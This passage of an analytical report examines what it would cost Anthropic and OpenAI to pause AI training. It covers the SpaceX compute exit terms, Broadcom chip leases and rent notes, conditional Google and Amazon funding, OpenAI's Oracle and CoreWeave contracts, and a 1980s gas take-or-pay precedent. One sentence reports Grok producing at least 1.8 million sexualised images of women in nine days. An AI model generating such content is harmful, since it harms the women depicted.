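Once the fixed periods are over, leaving would cost Anthropic three months' fees, or $9.3 billion at the full rate. SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC in June that either party could use its right to terminate "without adverse contractual consequences", which suggests there was no exit fee at that time. Anthropic could keep using the machines during the notice period, for customers or for safety research.

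Leaving would cost Anthropic more if it decided to pause in early December 2026, before either fixed period had ended. On Cape Fear Advisors' reading, Anthropic could leave the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, so it would owe between four and six months of fees. Anthropic has not disclosed how it divides the spending between the two agreements, so the total can only be estimated as a range, from $12.4 billion to $18.6 billion. It would be lower if Anthropic could give notice during a fixed period, to take effect when the period ends, which the summary in the S-1 does not rule out.

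How much Anthropic saves depends on how long the pause lasts. The next table shows the saving if the fixed periods have ended, Anthropic gives notice on the first day of the pause, and it would otherwise have paid the full rate throughout.

| Length of pause | Fees if Anthropic keeps the capacity | Fees if it gives notice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion | None |
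| 6 months | $18.6 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 12 months | $37.2 billion | $9.3 billion | $27.9 billion |
| 24 months | $74.4 billion | $9.3 billion | $65.1 billion |

The right to end the agreements would therefore help a lot in a long pause but not in a short one. A lab that expects to resume within three months would save nothing by leaving and would have to find replacement machines, so it would do better to keep the ones it has. Anthropic could also end one of the two agreements and keep the other.

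Ending the SpaceX agreements may not make Anthropic's money last longer, because its table of obligations may already omit the months it can cancel. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of that to longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX from October 2026 until the earliest date it could leave. If the $19.7 billion is for those payments, the estimate that Anthropic's money would last 30 months with no revenue already assumes that it gives notice as soon as it can.

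### The price of flexibility

Buyers generally pay more for computing when they commit for less time. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected prices per megawatt-year, meaning the price of one megawatt of computing capacity for a year:

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million |
| SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22 million to $50 million |
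| Three years (IREN) | More than $20 million |
| Five years (several contracts) | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Anthropic is probably near the bottom of HSBC's range, since on the June terms it paid about $5.27 an hour per chip, while Google paid $11.46. At $22 million, Anthropic would pay at most 10% more than under a three-year contract, or up to $3.4 billion of its $37.2 billion a year. It would pay between $5.6 billion and $20.8 billion a year more than under the five-year contracts.

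Purely as insurance against a year-long pause, the exit right is worth buying if the annual chance of such a pause is higher than the premium divided by the $27.9 billion saving. That threshold is about 12% if the premium is measured against a three-year contract, and between 20% and 75% if it is measured against the five-year ones. These figures are rough because the prices come from different dates and chips, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many chips its October terms cover. They suggest that a lab which thought a long pause fairly unlikely would not buy capacity this way just to keep the option open. Anthropic was short of machines and SpaceX had them, which was a more ordinary reason to pay the premium.

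### Where the machines would go

SpaceX told the SEC that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX would use it for its own models. SpaceX probably has a buyer already. In November, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that Google, which pays SpaceX $920 million a month, was asking for more.

If Anthropic paused and ended the agreements, it might therefore speed up the same work at Google or SpaceX. Paying $3.1 billion a month to keep the machines idle would not reliably prevent this, because SpaceX could also give 90 days' notice and then rent them to someone else.

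### A halt that SpaceX imposes

SpaceX could use its right to cancel to get a higher price. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports that in November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if computing became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the current price. At the full rate, that would be $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month. Musk replied that the arrangement worked in both directions, since SpaceX would lose income if computing became cheap. Cape Fear Advisors' price list gives Palihapitiya's argument some support. If Anthropic pays about $22 million per megawatt-year and had to replace the capacity at the $40 million short-term rate, its bill would rise to about $5.6 billion a month.

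Anthropic would lose a large amount of computing capacity if SpaceX ended the agreements. Anthropic is the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That share is about $5.0 billion, half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. SpaceX probably supplies less than half of Anthropic's capacity, because short-term computing costs more. Replacement capacity might also arrive late. SpaceX can first give notice in January 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic expects to make nearly all the payments on its conditional capacity after September 2027.

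Anthropic would have to decide how to use its remaining machines. Under pressure to keep serving paying customers, it might cut safety research as readily as training.

SpaceX has commercial reasons not to give notice. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Musk also promised a "reasonable off-ramp" in a post quoted in *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX* (2026), but a post is much weaker protection than a contract. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years (*Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, 2026). His main doubt was that Musk might change his mind.

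### The statement about harm to humanity

When the deal became public in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He added that the company reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took "actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduces the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and remarks that Musk would presumably decide for himself what counted as harm.

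No published contract text contains this right. Euronews (2026) noted that it was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed whether the contract included it. SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to file the agreements, and Cape Fear Advisors found no later SpaceX filing that names Anthropic. Both companies have published passages about termination, which mention the 90 days but not harm. The right could still exist in the unpublished agreements, perhaps in the acceptable-use rules that cloud suppliers commonly impose.

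Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can give notice for any reason, including a belief that Claude is harmful, so it has little need for such a clause then. The clause would matter if it let SpaceX act during a fixed period or take the machines back in less than 90 days. Both fixed periods are still running as of early December 2026, so the missing text matters most now.

SpaceX has attributed the short term to its own need for computing. Musk wrote in June that he thought SpaceX "might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

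### Whether a supplier can act as an outside brake

A safety carve-out held by the lab would differ from Musk's reclaim right in three ways. The lab knows its own test results, so it can stop before it releases a dangerous model, while SpaceX would mostly see harm after it had happened. Musk's wording refers to actions the AI has already taken. A lab can also stop one training run and keep its other machines running, but a supplier that reclaims a data centre stops everything in it. Finally, the lab would have to meet whatever standard its contract set for using the carve-out, whereas Musk has not defined harm. The commentator sensemaker objects that Anthropic would have nobody to appeal to.

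Even so, someone who doubts that labs will stop themselves might welcome a supplier with this power. Anthropic has strong financial reasons to keep going, and a supplier can act without its consent. Musk has also warned about the dangers of AI for years.

His judgments of Anthropic do not inspire much confidence, though. In February he called its models "misanthropic and evil", but in May he wrote that nobody he met there had set off his "evil detector", according to the Miami Herald. He attributed the change to meetings with senior staff, but SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public and needed a large customer for its data centres. His own company's record is poor too. Euronews reports that in early 2026 Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Others at SpaceX could not easily overrule him, since he controls the shareholder vote, according to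 SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Reclaiming the machines would also do little about a dangerous model that already exists. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX*, the customer keeps ownership of its AI models, so Anthropic could move Claude to its capacity at Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Ninety days is far too long to wait if a model is causing serious harm. Reclaiming the machines would do more to slow Anthropic's next training run, but SpaceX could then use the same chips to train Grok.

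SpaceX's willingness to act would probably depend more on the rental market for computing than on how dangerous Claude was. When computing is plentiful, SpaceX would struggle to replace Anthropic, its largest customer, and would have a reason to tolerate real harm. It could easily find another customer when computing is scarce, and a claim of harm would then give it a convenient way to weaken a competitor.

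## Chip leases and loans tied to Anthropic's growth

Outside lenders are paying for much of Anthropic's next generation of TPUs and relying on Anthropic's rent to get their money back. Broadcom arranged this financing and has also agreed to lend Anthropic part of the rent. Separately, Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic more money if it keeps growing.

### How the Broadcom arrangement works

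The arrangement has five steps:

1. Lenders provide money to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own particular assets and borrow against the income from them.
2. The vehicle buys AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. The vehicle leases the equipment to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic pays rent, and the vehicle uses it to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips are worth less than the debt, Broadcom makes up some of the difference. Lenders call this residual value support.

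The largest such deal dates from October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic filed its S-1. It provides $63 billion for chips that should start arriving in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). The three banks are arranging the first-lien loans, which the vehicle must repay first if money runs short. Blackstone has committed to provide second-lien loans, which are repaid after those. Broadcom's support equals the amount of the first-lien loans, so Blackstone depends more than the banks do on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips.

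Anthropic's five-year TPU lease totals $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. That averages about $25 billion a year, or $6.3 billion a quarter. The October vehicle probably finances only part of this lease, because repaying $63 billion over five years at an assumed 7% interest would take about $75 billion, leaving $50 billion of the rent to cover something else.

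Broadcom had already used this structure on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a vehicle that raised $34.5 billion, mainly from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it lacks that support and is repaid last.

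The two deals total about $97.5 billion. The vehicles owe this money, so it is not part of the $6.2 billion of debt that Anthropic reports, but the lenders still depend on Anthropic's rent.

As long as Anthropic pays its rent, the lenders have little reason to care whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. A training pause would worry them only if they thought it would eventually lead Anthropic to stop paying. Blackstone and the holders of the unsupported $4.5 billion would be the first to worry.

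*Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes Broadcom telling its investors in April that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". If the contract contained such a condition, Anthropic might be able to take fewer chips if a pause reduced its sales. More likely, Broadcom was just warning its shareholders, because lenders would hardly advance $63 billion against rent that the tenant could cut.

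### Paying the rent with notes

Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its rent with notes, or promises to pay Broadcom later. Rijo reports that the notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes under the equipment lease. Broadcom never hands over cash. When a $6.3 billion bill falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for that amount instead of cash. At the average rent, the $42 billion would cover about 20 months.

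The vehicle's lenders would still expect cash interest payments. Broadcom would presumably pay the vehicle and keep the note, or bring in a financing partner to do so, which KSL reports is allowed.

The notes carry 9% interest a year. Broadcom adds this interest to the debt every quarter, so Anthropic does not pay it in cash either. The debt grows by 2.25% a quarter, which turns $10 billion of notes into about $11.9 billion after two years ($10 billion × 1.0225⁸).

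Notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. At 13%, $10 billion grows to about $12.9 billion in two years, $1 billion more than at 9%. Rijo's description suggests that the higher rate applies only to notes issued during the period, and that older notes stay at 9%.

The term "Breach Period" suggests a time when Anthropic has broken a promise and not yet remedied it, but the name doesn't show which promises count. If only missed rent and similar failures count, a pause would raise the rate only if Anthropic stopped paying. If a sharp fall in revenue also counts, a service pause could raise the rate within months. The 13% rate implies that Anthropic can issue some notes while it is in breach.

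The notes could be useful to a lab that paused but kept paying its other bills. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its IPO, so it probably still has the full $42 billion available. But it cannot borrow early to build a reserve, because each note only replaces rent that is already due.

Broadcom may also be able to convert the notes into Anthropic shares. If a long pause had lowered the share price, Broadcom would have little reason to convert, and Anthropic would have to repay the notes with interest.

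### Whether a pause could cause a default

The most serious risk in the lease is acceleration, which makes future payments due immediately. According to KSL, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that certain "payment or performance defaults" could accelerate a substantial portion of its lease obligations. Such defaults would also limit how much of the $42 billion Anthropic could use to cover those payments. Missing one quarterly bill of about $6.3 billion could therefore cause tens of billions of dollars to come due at once.

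If the entire lease had come due after its November share sales, Anthropic could have paid the $125.2 billion, but that would have used half of the roughly $249.5 billion it had. A year or two into a service pause, it might not have enough. A paused lab that was short of cash would have good reason to pay this rent before its other bills.

A payment default occurs when Anthropic does not pay, and a performance default occurs when it breaks another promise. In equipment leases, these other promises usually include insuring the machines, maintaining them and giving the owner regular financial reports. Stopping a training run would not normally breach any of them.

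Suppose Anthropic paused training in early 2027 and told Broadcom it no longer wanted the leased chip racks due that summer. If the lease required Anthropic to accept the racks, refusing them could be a performance default even though Anthropic had paid every bill. To avoid this, Anthropic would have to take the racks and leave them idle, or get Broadcom to agree to a delay.

Another possible cause is a bank account that Anthropic opened for Broadcom's benefit. KSL reports that Anthropic deposited cash there in April 2026 and may have to add more "in certain circumstances". Such accounts protect a supplier if its customer gets into financial difficulty. Broadcom might therefore be able to demand a larger deposit after a pause, and Anthropic could default if it failed to pay.

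Leases that support loans also usually include a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the lessee to pay rent whatever happens once it has accepted the equipment. Article 2A of the UCC, which covers leases of goods, has a similar rule for many business leases of this kind. Anthropic's lease may have exceptions, but lenders would probably have refused to advance so much money if a voluntary pause could suspend the rent. They would also have wanted rent to continue if a government ordered Anthropic to stop training.

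A default on one contract could trigger defaults on others. A cross-default clause lets a lender treat a borrower's failure to pay another creditor as a default on the lender's own loan. Such clauses are standard in large corporate loans, so Anthropic's credit agreement probably contains one. If that clause covers the Broadcom lease, missing rent could stop Anthropic from borrowing the $14.8 billion it had not yet drawn at the end of September. Lenders would also want immediate repayment of anything it had already borrowed.

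A pause could stop Anthropic from borrowing under its credit agreement even if it had paid all its bills. Before each new loan, a borrower usually has to confirm that it is not in default, and sometimes also that its business has not suffered a "material adverse change". Withdrawing every model from sale would be much more likely to count as such a change than pausing training while sales held steady. A bank that was unsure could refuse to lend during the dispute, and Anthropic might need the money before a court decided.

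### Who would take over the chips

If Anthropic defaulted under the Apollo-led deal, Broadcom could either become the tenant itself or have the racks sold, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom would then pay any shortfall on the debt it supports. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom could owe at most $29 billion, according to the company's quarterly report, before counting anything it recovered from the chips. None of the companies involved had disclosed how much used TPUs might sell for.

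Google would be an obvious user of the TPUs, since it trains its own models on them. A default could therefore give Google a large amount of computing capacity that Anthropic had reserved.

Google may also be able to take over some of the buildings. Epoch AI counts five data centres, with $15.2 billion of debt in total, where the cloud company Fluidstack will rent space and supply it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. A default by Anthropic would not directly give Google that right, but it might leave Fluidstack, which relies on Anthropic's payments, unable to pay its rent.

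Anthropic would keep its models and could run them elsewhere. But if it had paused because it thought training larger models was dangerous, the default could help a competitor train such models.

Broadcom has strong reasons to prevent this. Anthropic should become its largest customer for computing chips in 2027, and Broadcom would have to compensate lenders after a default. It might prefer to delay deliveries or accept more notes. It would also have an interest in persuading Anthropic to end the pause, since it expects its AI chip revenue to double from about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year to $230 billion in 2028.

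### Google's money depends on revenue

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Its promise of up to $20 billion more depends on revenue targets and on certain conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies.

Press accounts of this deal differ. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, while Zinner separates the $10 billion Google has already invested from the $20 billion still to come. They agree on the total if Rijo's figure includes the earlier investment. Cape Fear Advisors found a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company" in the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which supports Zinner's figure for what remains.

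The amount still available may be smaller, because Google's option to buy shares alongside the IPO reduces the commitment. Google bought shares privately in November, and if that purchase used the whole option, only $10 billion is left.

The revenue targets cover the previous twelve months, so revenue earned before a pause would still count toward them for up to a year. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had paused on October 1, 2026. It uses Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $16.96 billion in the third quarter.

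| Twelve months ending | No sales after the pause | Sales drop by half | Sales stay steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $33.3 billion | $41.7 billion | $50.2 billion |
| March 2027 | $28.5 billion | $45.5 billion | $62.4 billion |
| June 2027 | $17.0 billion | $42.4 billion | $67.8 billion |
| September 2027 | $0 | $33.9 billion | $67.8 billion |

If sales stayed steady, the twelve-month figure would keep rising until June 2027, because recent quarters were much stronger than the ones they replaced. Even if sales dropped by half, it would rise until March. A six-month training pause might therefore not affect Google's funding.

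Whether flat sales would meet Google's targets depends on how fast the targets rise. Anthropic redacted them, but they probably differ from year to year, since Google agreed to provide money until the end of 2030. Sales that stayed at $67.8 billion might meet a target for 2027 but fall far short of one for 2029.

Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, which suggests that Google did not set them very high, at least for the early years. But Anthropic did so while its sales were growing extraordinarily fast and it was regularly releasing new models, so its record is weak evidence that it would meet the targets in a year when it released none.

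The conditions on computing agreements with other companies could matter sooner. If one of those conditions requires Anthropic to be in good standing under its Broadcom lease, defaulting on that lease would also cut off Google's money, even if Anthropic had met every revenue target. Google can also defer the funding that depends on those targets, which might delay money Anthropic had counted on.

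### Amazon's money depends on computing capacity

A pause might not delay the further $15 billion that Amazon has tied to milestones for computing capacity. If a milestone depends on how much capacity Amazon has delivered, Amazon could keep building during the pause and Anthropic would still qualify. If it depends on how much Anthropic has ordered or used, Anthropic could miss it. The public version of the agreement omits the capacity amounts.

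In either case, Anthropic would have to choose between saving money and raising it. It could ask Amazon to postpone new data centres, which would lower its bills during a long pause but also delay the milestones that release the $15 billion.

### How much of Anthropic's money is at risk

Together, these sources could provide about $92 billion. The table's last column is an inference from the published terms and from how such contracts usually work.

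| Source | Maximum available | Effect of a training pause with steady sales | Effect of withdrawing every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom notes | $42 billion, for TPU rent only | Probably still available | Available until a default, then limited |
| Google | $20 billion, perhaps only $10 billion | Available at first; later targets may be out of reach | Lost within months |
| Amazon | $15 billion | Depends on how the agreement measures capacity | Likely to stop if Anthropic cuts its orders |
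| Credit agreement | $14.8 billion | Probably still available | Banks may refuse to lend |

A service pause would cut off much of this money just as Anthropic needed it. Google and the banks want to lend to a growing company, so they set conditions that a shrinking one would fail. Anthropic can meet those conditions when its sales are strong and it needs the money less. If it stopped selling its models, it would need outside money to pay its suppliers, but it would soon fail Google's revenue test.

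Anthropic could pause for a few months without any of this funding, though losing it would shorten a very long pause. Its own cash and investments after the IPO were more than two and a half times as large as all four sources combined. The $92 billion would cover about nine months of its computing bills, at the average rate they fall due from October 2027.

Google and Amazon could also waive their conditions. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible loans at $238.7 billion at the end of September, so it would lose far more if Anthropic failed than if it released $15 billion early. But Amazon would not have to help, and it could ask Anthropic to resume training in return.

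## OpenAI's compute contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and others

OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth up to about $730 billion, but outsiders know very little about how it could get out of them. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026)) but had not published a registration statement as of November, so outsiders depend on its suppliers' disclosures.

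### What OpenAI has promised

The table starts from the count in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). It uses the maximum value of each contract, so OpenAI's minimum payments could be much lower.

| Supplier | Maximum value | Disclosed cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | None |
| Microsoft (Azure cloud) | $250 billion | None |
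| Amazon | About $138 billion | None |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Published contract, with redactions |
| Cerebras, a chip company | About $20 billion | Partly cancellable, according to AIStockWire |

The Amazon and Cerebras figures are inferences. AIStockWire gives $248 billion for Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. It gives $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras together, and subtracting CoreWeave's contracts leaves the Cerebras figure.

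The first three contracts make up 94% of the total, and no public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel them. Amazon and Microsoft may well have asked OpenAI for exit terms as strict as Anthropic's.

In June 2025, Oracle told the SEC about a contract that should bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Oracle, Adding It Up*. Oracle's filings do not name the customer, but this is probably the OpenAI contract, which Scott (2026) describes as $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, so the annual fees would have to rise well above $30 billion.

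OpenAI cannot pay such bills from its current sales. In a July presentation, it expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026, or 60% of Oracle's average annual fee (described in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI expected revenue to reach $350 billion in 2030, but it also expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in over the five years.

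OpenAI would need outside money to meet its computing commitments even if it never paused, and a pause would make that money harder to raise. Anthropic can nearly cover its next year's commitments from sales. Without a published cash balance and payment schedule for OpenAI, outsiders cannot estimate how many months it could keep meeting its commitments during a pause.

### What the CoreWeave contract requires

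OpenAI and CoreWeave signed three deals in 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion, according to CoreWeave's September announcement (CoreWeave, 2025). The contract discussed here is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, around the time of the second deal. A CoreWeave loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha refers to another master agreement, dated March 7, 2025, so the first and largest deal may have different terms.

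The May agreement probably has much the same effect as a take-or-pay contract, although it has no clause by that name. OpenAI reserves "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration" and owes the fees set out in separate order forms. The agreement cancels fees for services that CoreWeave fails to provide, but not for machines that OpenAI leaves idle. OpenAI also cannot withhold payment to offset money that CoreWeave owes it.

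OpenAI would need CoreWeave's agreement to resell the idle capacity. It could transfer the whole contract to another company with CoreWeave's consent, which CoreWeave cannot unreasonably refuse. The company taking over the contract might well be a competitor that had not paused.

Either side can end the CoreWeave agreement for cause or if the other becomes insolvent. OpenAI can also cancel an order if a force majeure event interrupts the service for 30 days. None of these rights applies if OpenAI pauses voluntarily. AIStockWire classifies the CoreWeave contracts as partly cancellable, which could refer to a cancellation right in the redacted text or the order forms.

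If OpenAI stopped paying and CoreWeave ended the agreement, CoreWeave would have to use its "best efforts" to transfer or sell the servers and deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI owed. CoreWeave could also set up the servers for a new customer, but the wording is unclear about whether it would have to deduct the new customer's rent.

OpenAI would get no such credit if it kept paying for idle machines. Depending on the redacted terms, a deliberate default could therefore cost OpenAI less than honouring the contract. But a default would frighten its other suppliers and investors, so OpenAI would do better to ask CoreWeave to take the servers back on similar terms.

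The agreement also requires OpenAI to warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees at any time in the next four months. Pausing training would not trigger this duty as long as OpenAI had enough money, but withdrawing ChatGPT from sale might trigger it almost immediately.

CoreWeave redacted several terms that would affect the cost of a pause:

| Redacted term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
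| What OpenAI owes if CoreWeave ends the contract for non-payment | It sets the debt from which CoreWeave deducts the proceeds of the servers |
| A sentence after the permitted reasons for ending the contract | It could add another way out or restrict the existing ones |
| The time allowed to fix a breach or a missed payment | It determines how long the two sides have to negotiate |
| How long services continue after termination | OpenAI has to pay for this period and cannot refuse the services to save money |
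| What happens after OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pay | CoreWeave might be able to demand a deposit or other security |
| The cap on each side's liability | It limits damages, though not unpaid fees |
| A sentence about transferring the contract | It could limit OpenAI's ability to pass the contract to another company |

The order forms would show other important terms, including prices, dates and any prepayments. The master agreement lets CoreWeave apply prepayments to what OpenAI owes after termination, so a large prepayment would weaken OpenAI's bargaining position.

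### Government orders and dangerous uses

The cost of a government-ordered pause would depend on who received the order. If a regulator ordered OpenAI to stop training, CoreWeave's machines would still be available and OpenAI would still have to pay for them. The contract's force majeure clause covers government restrictions but does not excuse payment.

If a regulator with authority over CoreWeave ordered it to switch the machines off, OpenAI would owe no fees for the shutdown, unless a breach by OpenAI was the sole cause. If the order counted as force majeure, OpenAI could cancel after 30 days and recover its unused prepayments. A government that wanted to protect OpenAI's finances during a pause would therefore do better to direct its order at the data centre.

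CoreWeave has almost no power to stop OpenAI on safety grounds. It can suspend service only for a few listed reasons, such as a binding government demand or unpaid bills. If OpenAI uses the machines illegally or breaks CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave cannot end the agreement on those grounds and can only seek compensation for claims that others bring against CoreWeave. Musk, by contrast, claims a right to reclaim SpaceX's machines from Anthropic. An AI developer that negotiates hard for reliable service, as OpenAI evidently did, also removes one of the few outside checks on how it uses the machines.

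### How a stop would reach lenders

If a pause led OpenAI to stop paying its suppliers, the losses would spread to the banks and investors that financed the data centres.

CoreWeave says it borrowed $2.6 billion, in a loan led by Morgan Stanley and MUFG, to buy and maintain equipment for a long-term OpenAI contract. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave would have to repay the loan from other income or find another customer for the equipment. OpenAI would share some of the loss, because it received $350 million of CoreWeave stock as part of its first deal with CoreWeave (CoreWeave, 2025).

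Oracle has much more at stake. In September, Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned. If that includes the full $300 billion from OpenAI, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of it. No customer provided 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026. But Oracle expects total revenue of at least $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, and a customer paying $30 billion would account for a third of that.

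Oracle is spending heavily before most of this money arrives. In the year to May 2026, it spent $23.7 billion more cash than it generated, according to its annual results. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) warns that if key customers did not pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" and the associated loans. Its data centre leases also typically differ in length from its customer contracts.

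Oracle announced on November 20 that it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If the contract would have lapsed without financing, as some of Anthropic's would, Oracle has now probably met that condition, which would close off one way for OpenAI's bill to shrink. Oracle's lenders will expect repayment whether or not OpenAI is training models.

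Large cloud companies could absorb a loss more easily than companies that specialize in renting out computing. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein sees limited near-term risk for the large providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks the specialists would be more exposed if shortages eased, because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand.

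### Why suppliers might settle

The suppliers would press OpenAI to resume, and their lenders would press them to collect what OpenAI owed. But forcing OpenAI into bankruptcy could leave the suppliers with a large unpaid claim and no major tenant, so they would also have a strong reason to compromise.

A supplier could most easily give up payments for capacity it had not yet built. In May 2026, Oracle expected to earn only 12% of its contracted revenue over the following twelve months. Oracle can also delay some of its spending. If OpenAI announced a pause early enough, Oracle could buy chips for later data centres at a later date, which would cost it less than losing rent on finished ones.

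Oracle would also be under less pressure when customers had paid for the chips themselves. Verdict reports that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under Oracle's large AI contracts, which reduced how much money Oracle had to raise. Oracle has not disclosed how much of this, if any, came from OpenAI. A lab that had paid for its chips in advance would have less to gain from a settlement, because it would already have spent the money.

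Lenders could slow a renegotiation. A loan that depends on a customer contract usually restricts the borrower's right to change that contract, so OpenAI might have to persuade CoreWeave's lenders as well as CoreWeave. Microsoft could be more flexible, since it has a large business and holds OpenAI shares and a licence to OpenAI's models. It could accept a lower Azure commitment in exchange for something else.

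### The gas contracts of the 1980s

US gas pipelines once faced a similar problem on a large scale. They bought gas from producers under long take-or-pay contracts and resold it, mostly to local utilities. When the market changed in the mid-1980s, their contracts still required them to buy gas at prices they could no longer recover from customers, according to Judge Stephen Williams in *Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation*, a 1992 appeals court decision.

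By the end of 1985, pipelines had settled about $3.5 billion of claims but still faced an estimated $6.5 billion. In May 1987, *The Natural Gas Industry* (1987) put the outstanding amount at $6.78 billion. It had fallen to $2.3 billion by September 1989, according to a survey by the pipelines' trade association reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* (1990). Pipelines and gas producers each had a reason to prefer their own estimates, and the producers published lower ones.

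The US Department of Energy discussion paper *Resolving take-or-pay liabilities* found that many of the disputes ended in voluntary renegotiation. The average buyout rate between April and September 1989 was apparently 37 cents on the dollar (Oil & Gas Journal printed "370 on the dollar", almost certainly a misprint). At that rate, a pipeline could settle a $100 million claim for $37 million.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, made the problem worse before it tried to fix it. *Restructuring the Natural Gas Industry* (Griggs, 1986) describes FERC's Order 436 of October 1985, which encouraged pipelines to carry gas that customers had bought directly from producers. Customers could then find cheaper gas, so the pipelines sold less of their own and fell further behind on their minimum purchases.

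An appeals court struck down the order in 1987, and that August FERC reinstated the order's main rules on an interim basis as Order 500, according to FERC. The new order gave pipelines a credit against what they owed a producer when they carried that producer's gas to other buyers. It had little effect at first, and less than 2% of the gas that pipelines carried between April and September 1989 earned any credit.

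FERC also let pipelines charge their customers for part of the settlement costs, with each customer's share based on how much it had cut its purchases in the past. An appeals court ruled this an unlawful way to set rates, as a Justice Department (1989) brief explains. FERC declined to use another power that, according to the pipelines, could have resolved $900 million to $2.3 billion of the remaining claims.

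The episode suggests that a legally sound take-or-pay contract can still bring in much less than its face value when many buyers cannot afford to pay. But the settlements took years. A lab that paused for six months might resume before it reached a settlement, so it would need enough money to keep paying in the meantime.

Even a settlement as generous as the gas industry's would be expensive for OpenAI. If it skipped an average year of payments to Oracle and settled the debt at 37 cents on the dollar, it would owe about $22 billion instead of $60 billion. The $22 billion is still more than 60% of its expected revenue for 2026.

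### Computing contracts that have already changed

Microsoft is ending a 2023 agreement to rent computing capacity from Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The agreement covered older Nvidia chips for the Bing search engine. Neither the deal's value nor the terms of Microsoft's exit are public, so Microsoft may be using a contractual right to leave rather than negotiating a way out.

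Oracle may not lose much. It has told investors that customers renewing contracts for four-year-old hardware were paying 20% more than before. If Oracle can rent Microsoft's machines to someone else at a higher price, it has little reason to insist on the old agreement. Oracle has also ended a contract itself, cancelling a $7 billion agreement with the Chinese company Tencent weeks after signing it (ServerNews' *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026)).

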